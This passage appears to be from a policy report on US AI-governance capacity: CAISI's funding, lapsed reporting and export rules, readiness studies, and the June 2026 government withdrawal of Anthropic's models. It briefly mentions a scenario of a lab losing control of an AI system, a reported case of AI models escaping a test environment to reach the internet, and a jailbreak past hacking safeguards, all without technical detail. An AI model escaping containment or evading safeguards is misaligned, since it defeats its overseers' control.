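In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the new executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers. But CAISI's reports had also covered Chinese models, including security flaws in DeepSeek's, and businesses could use them when choosing what to install. The Republican senator Ted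 Budd made this point in a letter asking for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The pause also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well CAISI does its work.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Christiano, CAISI's most prominent researcher, remained there as a senior technical adviser but agreed to stay out of anything to do with OpenAI and all model evaluations, which were the office's main job.

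By November officials had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the arrangement anonymously to the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics feared that political staff could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others thought closeness to the president might bring it attention and money. Both could happen. A testing office is of little use if nobody listens to it or if nobody outside the White House can trust its results. Because the arrangement is informal, there may be little record to show which effect it is having.

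Most of this is what Freeman and Jacobs call structural deregulation. It affected CAISI's leadership and reputation but hardly touched its budget.

### The British comparison

The usual comparison is with the UK's AI Security Institute, which does similar work and has more money. Sources differ on how much more, mainly because they count the American funding differently.

| Source | American figure | British figure | Ratio |
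|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | $10 million a year, appropriation only | about $80 million a year (implied) | about 8 |
| Transformer | $15 million a year, including the loan | just under $90 million a year (implied) | almost 6 |

Both comparisons put the British institute's spending at $80 million to $90 million a year. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its total budget to the task, which makes the gap look wider still. That figure looks too high. The federal government spends roughly four times as much as the British government, which would give about $350 million, unless IFP left out a large part of British spending. A share of the budget is also an odd measure, because testing whether a model can help make a pathogen costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

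The British institute also has more than three times the staff, and it seems to get more done. When OpenAI and Anthropic released their leading models in mid-2026, the accompanying safety documents listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, according to Transformer. This suggests that the British institute does more but does not prove it, because CAISI may have found flaws that the government kept secret, or the two offices may have divided the work. The British institute has no direct power over developers either, so its influence must come from its expertise and its connections inside government.

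Its growth also helps answer how long a testing team takes to build, a question Leicht and Phillips-Robins left open. The institute went from dozens of staff to hundreds in about two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, an announcement about an employee who had worked on that expansion. The announcement gives no exact counts, but two years is a fair guess at how long this takes when a government provides the money and wants the result.

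### Support for a larger CAISI

The administration also proposed a larger role for CAISI. Its July 2025 Action Plan recommended that the centre bring AI experts into government, develop tests and standards, watch for foreign models with hidden backdoors, and share what it learned. The plan did not fund these tasks. IFP estimated that they would cost $84 million a year, or $26 million for a minimal version without much of the work with industry and foreign partners.

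In its 2027 budget request, the administration asked for $27 million, close to IFP's minimal version. The request included 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). It also included $5 million for research on frontier models and for publishing evaluations of them. The administration had prepared the request by April 2026, but in June it told CAISI to stop publishing. Policy towards the centre may have come from several groups of officials who wanted different things, more than from a plan to weaken it.

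The same request would cut NIST's total budget by 54 percent, to $854 million. Two thirds of that cut comes from ending one-time projects that Congress had added. Excluding those projects, the budget would still fall by about 28 percent. Funding for NIST's biotechnology work would fall by a third, to $38 million, which could weaken preparation for a biological emergency.

Kratsios told Congress in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". The House science committee had already voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he withdrew an amendment for that sum because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need, but Transformer's sources said a House rule stopped the committee from going above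 $20 million. OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre, although CAISI tests its models.

These are only proposals, and Congress may not approve the funding requested. But they are evidence against the claim that the administration set out to leave the country without this capacity. A bill establishing CAISI in law would also prevent a later president from abolishing it by order, a protection it never had under President Biden.

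### What the 2023 policy would have built

If the 2023 order had stayed in force and nobody had dismissed the new hires, the government would probably have had a few hundred more AI specialists in late 2025 than it did, most of them in ordinary agency work. The plan was for about 750 by September 2025, but the surge had recruited about 250 in its first year, and at that pace the total would have been nearer 500. Some would have left for better pay.

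The testing centre would probably not have been much bigger. Congress first gave it $10 million for fiscal 2024, when President Biden was in office and the order was in full effect. IFP estimates the full cost of a technical employee at $350,000 a year, so even $15 million would pay for only about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. Nothing in that record suggests that the United States was going to build an institute as large as Britain's. The case for one became much stronger after Mythos in April 2026, but with a two-year lead time, an institute started then would not have been ready until 2028.

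The small budget looks like the ordinary neglect that Healy and Malhotra described. A continuation would more plausibly have preserved the director, the publication of results, and the few hundred specialists elsewhere. That loss is real, but much smaller than the gap between CAISI and its British counterpart, which critics often use to illustrate it.

### Whether the losses last

An agency can regain its staff numbers without regaining its experience. In 2019 the Agriculture Department moved most posts at two research agencies, the Economic Research Service and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, from Washington to Kansas City. Most of the employees told to move left instead. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2022 that both agencies had shrunk after the move, and that the Economic Research Service had produced fewer of its main reports while the National Institute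 of Food and Agriculture had taken longer to process grants. After about two years, staff numbers and output had largely recovered, but most employees were new and had less experience at their agency.

This is the best measured case of its kind, and the evidence is mixed. The agencies took two years to recover from losing so many people, less time than critics of such moves tend to expect. But the department wanted them to keep working and recruited to fill the posts. Counts of reports and grants are also a poor measure of whether an agency would notice something unusual, which takes judgement that an emergency requires and new staff may lack.

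Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding. The office had about 140 staff, who studied technical questions for legislators. The law that created it is still in force, so Congress could reopen it just by funding it. Legislators have tried several times to restore the funding, without success. The Government Accountability Office took over part of the work from 2002 but did not set up a dedicated science and technology team until 2019. It is hard to judge how well Congress managed without the Office of Technology Assessment, because nobody can point to the studies it didn't write. For the same reason, no group of voters ever demanded its return.

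The two cases seem to differ in whether someone in power wanted the work done. By that test, CISA's prospects are mixed, because the administration is both hiring for it and proposing to cut it. CAISI's funding prospects are fairly good, since both parties want to give it more money. Its prospects for independence are worse, because the people who would have to restore that independence now receive its reports.

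A government without permanent staff might still manage with surge capacity, the ability to bring in outside experts within days. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concluded that the United States does not have it. Even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. A Secret clearance ordinarily adds several months, and the highest clearances can take over a year.

Each route limits agencies' access to AI experts. One lets agencies share the cost of an outside expert's salary with the expert's employer, but it excludes for-profit companies, which include the leading AI developers. Another lets agencies hire people from companies as consultants, but they may not do work that regular employees already do. Many AI researchers in the United States are not citizens and can't get a security clearance. Many others hold shares or options in AI companies, and few would sell them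 to serve in government for several weeks.

These figures describe normal procedure. In an emergency, officials can grant interim clearances and consult a company's experts by telephone without hiring them. This would help during an attack on software if the company also wanted to stop it. It would help less if the company's own model were the problem, because its employees would then be advising the government about their employer.

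The study treats permanent staff as only part of the answer, because keeping hundreds of specialists at private-sector pay would cost too much and the most current knowledge is usually outside government. Its main proposal is a reserve of experts who already have clearances and train together, as military reservists do. According to ARI's *America's military is racing to integrate AI*, a presidential memorandum orders the creation of a reserve of outside AI experts for national security. If officials carry out the order, the reserve could shorten the response from months to days at modest cost. They would still need people in government who can recognise a good AI specialist and persuade one to join. LawAI recommends hiring recruiters for this, and Quirarte, who had done that job for the talent surge, had already left.

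## Reporting channels, legal authorities and emergency plans: what lapsed or was never made

Even with a much larger staff, CAISI would have needed information from developers to judge a model, and legal authority to act if the results were bad. By January 2025 the government had started arranging to get this information but had done little to create that authority. Some of the arrangements were in operation, others were only proposals, and a few existed only in think-tank papers, though critics tend to list them all as things the country lost.

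| Arrangement | January 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal survey of AI developers | Carried out once, in January 2024 | No order requires another |
| Quarterly reports from developers | Proposed | Not in force |
| Export control on model weights | Issued, with compliance due in May 2025 | Repealed |
| Incident reports to California, New York and the EU | EU law passed, not yet applied | All three require them |
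| Federal plan for a dangerous model | None known | None known |
| Power to suspend a model for a few days | An idea | An idea |

### Reporting under the Defense Production Act

The 2023 order required the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report to it. The work went to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys the industries that supply the armed forces. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. This was a single survey, and answers about future training runs soon go out of date.

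In September 2024 BIS proposed to make the reporting regular. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), its proposal in the Federal Register, would have required reports on training runs of more than 10^26 operations. It would also have covered computing clusters with internal connections faster than 300 gigabits a second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that limit, running at full capacity, would reach the training threshold in under twelve days. BIS thought that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold, and that between zero and 15 companies would have to report. It planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequences, with a threshold a thousand times lower.

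The procedure had four steps:

1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS about any such training run or cluster that it planned for the next six months.
2. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to follow-up questions.
4. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this each quarter, for seven quarters.

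The questions would cover training plans, security, who held the model and the results of any red-teaming. BIS was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit flaws in software, or copy itself. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) pointed out that these topics were a minimum, which would have given BIS very broad access to information.

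BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees across the whole industry. Winter and Bullock later described the burden as one email from each company every few months, which understates it because questions follow each email. But the burden was still tiny for companies of this size. Refusing to answer could have brought civil or criminal penalties. The Defense Production Act sets the criminal penalty at a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for an AI company, though the prison term might deter its executives.

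The rule would have given officials up to six months' notice of a large training run, which is useful for planning, but it was less suited to alerting them to a sudden danger. If a company answered its questions in mid-May and discovered a dangerous ability the next day, its next notification would not be due until mid-July, and its answers to the questions that followed would not be due until mid-August. *AI Emergency Preparedness* also found a gap in the 2023 order, which required companies to share the results of safety tests but not to run any. If engineers noticed something alarming outside a formal test, the company did not have to tell anyone.

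A warning also probably wouldn't have got much further than BIS. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, written while the order was in force, noted that BIS had been given neither the job of passing warnings on nor the resources to do it. BIS shared only limited information with the rest of the government. The federation proposed that Congress fund an office there to sort between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, and put one agency in charge of each kind of threat. If a developer reported that its model could break into computer systems, for example, the office would alert CISA, which would check the claim and then arrange for infrastructure companies to use the model to find and patch flaws in their own systems. The office would have cost $8 million a year, nearly as much as CAISI's entire appropriation.

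The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. When President Trump revoked the 2023 order, BIS no longer had instructions to collect the reports, but the Defense Production Act remained law and a later president could order another survey under it. As of January 2025, the government had used that power on AI developers only once, to conduct a survey.

### Doubts about the legal basis

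BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information needed to administer the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Governments had mostly used it for one-off studies of a single industry (BIS had done one on AI in 1994). Several prominent Republicans called the reporting duty unlawful. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, told BIS that an emergency statute should not be used in ordinary times for purposes with no direct link to defence production. President George H. W. Bush had made a similar objection when he signed a renewal of the act in 1992, saying that collecting such data in peacetime would intrude on the people who own and work in American businesses.

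Bullock thought this was a reasonable objection to the policy but a poor legal argument. The act doesn't require a survey to end. It defines national defence to include energy, homeland security and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the act well outside military production, for instance to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Bullock also thought a lawsuit was unlikely, because probably only the companies that had to report could bring one. Anthropic and OpenAI had both commented on the rule without opposing compulsory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times, and OpenAI asked for standardised questions limited to national security.

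The textual argument is persuasive. The practical argument is weaker, because any one of as many as 15 companies could have sued, and a company that accepts a rule from one president may fight it under the next. The courts never had to decide. Bullock had expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule unless a new administration changed course, which is what happened.

Because the information had to serve the purposes of the act, BIS justified the reporting rule mainly by the needs of defence suppliers, who would want to know whether models were reliable and secure enough to build into their products. It also mentioned weapons and cyberattacks, as threats for which the defence industry should prepare. The act keeps companies' answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. This protects trade secrets, but could have made it difficult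 to warn a hospital or a state health department.

The act is also temporary. Most of its powers lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed them, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Congress restored them in November. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few provisions that never expire, but the power to demand information is not among them, so for several weeks no president could have ordered a new AI survey under the act. An earlier lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991, according to the spending watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The act was due to expire again in September 2026, but the administration was still invoking it that October to raise fuel production, as CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported.

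The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the main law on sharing information about cyberattacks, is in a similar position. It shields companies that share such information from some kinds of legal liability. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a funding bill in September 2026 extended the act only to 11 December. Few people in Congress want either law to expire. These lapses look like ordinary neglect, and a president who had kept the 2023 order would have faced them too.

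### The export control on model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mostly covered exports of advanced chips. The rule also created a new export category, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models. The category included only closed-weight models, those whose developers have not published the weights.

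These were the first export restrictions of their kind, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. As in the 2023 order, whether a model was covered depended on the computation used to train it. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* notes that BIS could adjust the threshold. Developers would in many cases have needed a licence to copy a covered model to a data centre abroad, which would have given officials information and the power to block the transfer. The control would have done little about theft, because it relied on people applying for licences.

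It would also have done little about people abroad who use a model over the internet. BIS had long held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American servers, as long as they can't download it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Most customers use frontier models this way and never receive the weights.

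The Trump administration took until November 2026 to rescind the rule, although many accounts say it did so in May 2025. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. BIS sent a partial repeal to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS removed the weights category on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

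The export category for model weights was therefore still law in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used other export powers against Anthropic's models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay about that decision, mentions the category as an alternative that was no longer available, though the government had only promised publicly not to enforce it. Even without that promise, the category would have been a poor fit, because the department wanted to stop the models from being used by foreigners, who had no access to the weights.

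Agencies normally repeal a rule through the public procedure that Freeman and Jacobs describe, but the Commerce Department suspended this one with a press release. GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The department replied that it was only explaining how it would use its enforcement discretion. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the unenforced rule, because the government has five years to act on a violation.

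Companies never had to comply, so BIS gained no experience of licensing weights. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the rule, is still in force, so a later administration could bring back the control on weights. The November 2026 rule also requires a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres providing significant computing power to Chinese companies, and it extends licensing to chips bound for five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil.

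### What the readiness assessments found

Two studies tried to judge how ready the government was for an AI emergency, one from each side of the change of administration. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, from 2024, used a form of scenario analysis. Its authors chose a threat, wrote a plausible story about it, and asked how the government would find out and what it could do. They wrote three main stories:

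- A company hands most of its AI research to an AI system, progress accelerates, and the company loses control of the system.
- A foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model, probably with help from an insider.
- A company publishes a model's weights, and users find a cheap way round the safeguards against making biological weapons.

The study found weaknesses at every stage. A developer's employees would probably be the first to see the danger, but they might not know whom to contact in government. The AI Safety Institute could test only what companies chose to show it. A junior official who received a warning might not know where to send it, and a senior official might not see why a model that is good at AI research is a security problem. The National Preparedness Report, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's assessment of the country's readiness for disasters, did not cover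 AI risks.

The 2025 policy can't have caused these gaps, because they existed while the 2023 order was in force and the talent surge was hiring. It did remove the reporting duty, which the study had called a useful first step. If the Biden administration would have gone on to close the other gaps, the policy also made them less likely to close. The study's recommendations included monthly interviews with researchers at the leading companies, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, written plans and regular drills. None of these would take years to set up, though its proposal to base inspectors inside the companies probably would.

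CNAS published the other assessment in November 2025. It compared the administration's Action Plan with three abilities it thought the government needed: to notice new risks, to change policy quickly and to contain an incident. The plan directed officials to add AI to CISA's playbooks for responding to cyberattacks and called for a centre where companies could share information about AI threats. CNAS thought this a good foundation but found that many of the plan's items still needed legal authority, detailed rules and money. It wanted AI companies to help with both the playbooks and the centre, and it asked for contingency plans, regular exercises and a way to learn from each incident. CISA, which had to revise the playbooks, was losing about a third of its staff at the time.

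Neither study shows how the government would perform in an emergency. People who write a scenario choose the threat, and a story in which officials cope well gives them little to recommend. *AI Emergency Preparedness* calls its scenarios illustrative and its particular story of an AI takeover quite unlikely. A scenario can show that no one is responsible for a task, but not how likely the emergency is or how well officials would improvise. CNAS compared the Action Plan with an ideal, so its review doesn't show whether the previous administration would have been better prepared by then.

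One incident has made the first of the three stories somewhat less remote. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed what CNAS calls the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test environment and gaining unauthorised access to the internet. This fell far short of a takeover, but the public learned of it from the developer, much as the 2024 study had assumed that developers would be the first to know.

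A tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an invented crisis, would be better evidence than a written scenario, because participants may do something the scenario's author did not expect. The Future Society, a nonprofit, works with federal officials, congressional staff and state agencies to test how well existing AI laws would work in a national security crisis. Exercises are also limited, because the right people are already in the room, they know the crisis isn't real, and their decision to shut down a model doesn't lower any company's share price.

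### Reports to California, New York and Brussels

Developers do not have to report incidents to the US federal government, but California, New York and the European Union now require them to report some, as The Future Society notes. California's law, SB 53, gives a developer 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

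California also collects some of the information the federal rule would have covered. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. But an incident report is not advance notice of a training run. Most incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong, whereas the Federation of American Scientists stresses that its early-warning system would deal with dangerous abilities before anyone had used them to cause harm. The federal proposal would also have covered large computing clusters, and the order behind it required companies to report the clusters' locations. According to The Future Society, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

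A report to a state does not enable the federal government to respond. California's emergency office can coordinate ambulances and evacuations, but it can't restrict exports or order an intelligence agency to find out whether a foreign government has a stolen model. The European Commission can fine a developer that sells in Europe, but it has no duty to pass a report to Washington. California's officials are allowed but not required to share reports with the federal government. Even if they did, someone in Washington would have to be responsible for reading them, and The Future Society points out that no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

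Part of this gap would be quick to close. The reports exist, and an agreement to share them might take weeks or months to negotiate, compared with about two years to build a testing team. In an emergency, a federal official could telephone state officials in Sacramento, but working out what to do with their answer at short notice is harder.

### Emergency powers

Rasser wanted a short suspension, long enough for evaluators to examine a model, but this remains a proposal. Other proposals would give the government much weaker or much stronger powers. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed early-warning system would not restrict how companies run their business. *AI Emergency Preparedness* describes a scenario in which officials would halt development of the AI system involved and secure its weights within 48 hours of detecting runaway AI research, and the government would then probably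 nationalise AI development of that kind.

Existing emergency laws fit AI badly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners, but it does not allow controls on "informational materials". A model's output arguably falls into that category, according to Harvard Law Review. A House bill to reform the Defense Production Act, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would change how that act is structured. Congress could use the bill to write a law better suited to AI and to settle whether the act's power to demand information covers AI developers.

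There is a serious civil-liberties case against broad powers. Shutting down a widely used model interrupts the lawful speech and work of everyone who relies on it, most of whom have nothing to do with the danger. The government may also act in secret. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order was a confidential letter sent without warning, and the public could read it only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

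Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergency and spread to new purposes. For example, Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 for the Korean War, has renewed it at least 53 times by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count, and has widened its definition of national defence to include energy and space. A libertarian could fairly object that the AI survey continued this pattern. But in 1953, the year the fighting in Korea ended, Congress let four of the act's seven original authorities expire, including the powers to requisition property and to control prices and wages. Letting powers expire may be harder after an AI emergency, which might not have so clear an end.

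Expiry dates are the usual safeguard against powers that last too long, but they can leave the government unprepared, as the lapse in autumn 2025 did. Congress might do better to make the power to question developers permanent, since it does limited harm and is most useful when officials have practised using it. The power to stop a model could last only a few days unless a court extended it. Most civil-liberties objections are much weaker against a power that narrow. But Congress would have to write it before an emergency, and until it does, officials who want to stop a model will have to stretch broader laws written for other purposes.

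## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models as a test

In June 2026, after seventeen months of loosening AI policy, the administration wanted to take a frontier model off the market. It had no law written for that purpose, so it used export controls. The episode is the closest thing so far to a real test of the argument from unbuilt capacity.

### From Mythos to the June order

Anthropic announced Mythos in April and at first gave it only to selected organisations. The administration's tone changed within weeks. President Trump endorsed an AI "kill switch", according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Fortune (2026) quoted the White House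 economic adviser Kevin Hassett, who wanted models that might create vulnerabilities to be released to the public only after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Such a requirement would have been far stricter than the 2023 order.

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June was much milder. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of hacking ability. A May draft had allowed 90 days of access, and some in the industry had wanted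 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also barred interpreting these provisions as authority for compulsory licensing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model and provided no new funding. The Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, though it had not specifically requested funding for one in its 2027 budget. CAISI had only an indirect role, through its parent agency. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that some officials had wanted AI security to stay with the traditional national security agencies. If so, CAISI's role was small because of a dispute over which agencies should handle AI security, and a larger staff would not have changed that.

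### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of a stronger model, Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from using its hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, or way past the safeguards, and told Anthropic.

The government learned of the finding more haphazardly. Fortune (2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the NSA to check the claim, and that the NSA concluded users could get past the safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

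At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that Lutnick had given no details of the danger, and argued that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Most outside security experts seem to have sided with Anthropic, and a group of them wrote to the government asking it to reverse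 the decision.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", terms Lutnick did not explain, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Axios reported that Fable 5 stayed offline because the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved it. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day.

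By then, according to CyberScoop, Anthropic had added a new filter that it said blocked the reported techniques 99.9 percent of the time. The filter also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI had been instructed not to publish its assessments, so the public account of its findings came from Anthropic, whose model it had tested.

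### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department's power came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. The letter was lawful only if each of four steps held.

1. The department could use an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. Such a letter takes effect at once, without public consultation.
2. The danger fell under the provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation, section 744.22, on items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
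3. The models were "technology", which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use some other item.
4. A foreigner who uses a model receives a "release" of that technology. A release to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

The first step is fairly secure. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the department had already used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

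The second is shakier because the military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, while the licence requirement covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that ground. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

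The third step is incomplete because Lutnick never named the other item that people supposedly needed Fable or Mythos to develop, produce or use. Mayer Brown thinks this was the first time the department had treated a model itself, apart from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

The fourth step is the weakest, because it contradicts BIS's long-held view that remote use of software is not an export. BIS had also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. House members presumably thought BIS didn't already have that power.

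The department's best argument probably rests on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Enough access could then amount to a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review questions this argument because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs, even though an engineer can, with effort, recover their source code. Rozenshtein discusses another theory, that a single answer might count as technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack tool. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop those answers, and the two sides disputed whether they could.

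A control on the weights would have had a firmer legal basis. But as Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, only access to the models crosses the border. A control on the weights would therefore mainly have locked out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, by which time it had already got most of what it wanted. Freeman and Jacobs worried that courts act too slowly to save an agency from being dismantled, and a company facing an improvised restriction has much the same problem.

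### Which missing tools would have mattered

More model testers would probably not have changed the decision. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, in which CAISI's work counted for little. Kessler gave Congress a different impression. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and named CAISI as the office in the department that does such evaluations. He did not describe CAISI's findings.

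The NSA's and CAISI's findings are compatible because a very strong safeguard can still have a flaw. Officials had no agreed rule for how serious a flaw must be to justify withdrawing a model. Hoefer (2026) argues in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the government already had the expertise to assess models but had published no standard linking an assessment to a restriction.

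Hoefer then gives a reason to think that expertise matters after all. An agency could ask whether a model adds to what attackers can already do with other models, or only whether it has a dangerous ability. The first standard requires detailed, current knowledge of every rival model. The second is much easier to apply, so an agency with few experts is likely to end up using it and restrict far more than it needs to. Anthropic's whole defence was that other models could do the same things, which a well-staffed office with some influence could have checked within days.

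The lapsed reporting rule would have added little. It would have told officials about training plans and developers' own tests, but the government had already helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release. The worrying information came from another company two days after the release. A standing channel for outside researchers would have suited this case better, because the finding would have gone to evaluators before it reached the treasury secretary. Researchers without access to a cabinet member could also have used it. Such a channel might take weeks to set up, so its absence does not support the claim that capacity takes years to build.

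A law that let officials suspend a model for a few days, and required them to give reasons, would have mattered most. Officials would not have had to present a worry about a model's safeguards as a rule about foreigners, and Anthropic's researchers could have kept working on the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a law two days before the letter arrived. But officials did not have this power under President Biden either, so nobody removed it in 2025, and keeping the 2023 order would not have created it.

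Writing a plan in advance would have required few resources. Six days after the models went offline, the four House members were still asking who could restore access and by what criteria. An official had told Axios that the models must stay offline until the government's own security systems were "hardened", perhaps within a few weeks. If taken at face value, this statement is the best evidence in the episode that the government had failed to build capacity it needed, because better-defended networks would have given it less to fear, and CISA had lost about a third of its staff. But government networks cannot have become much safer in 18 days, so Anthropic's new filter and its promises more likely explain why the models returned.

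### What happened to allies

Several allied governments were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in important systems, and the order cut them off without notice. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi points out that it also shut out Britain's AI Security Institute, one of Anthropic's main testing partners. The order was meant to reduce the danger from a model, but it stopped some of the people best able to find the model's flaws from examining it. The exemptions of 26 June went to American organisations first.

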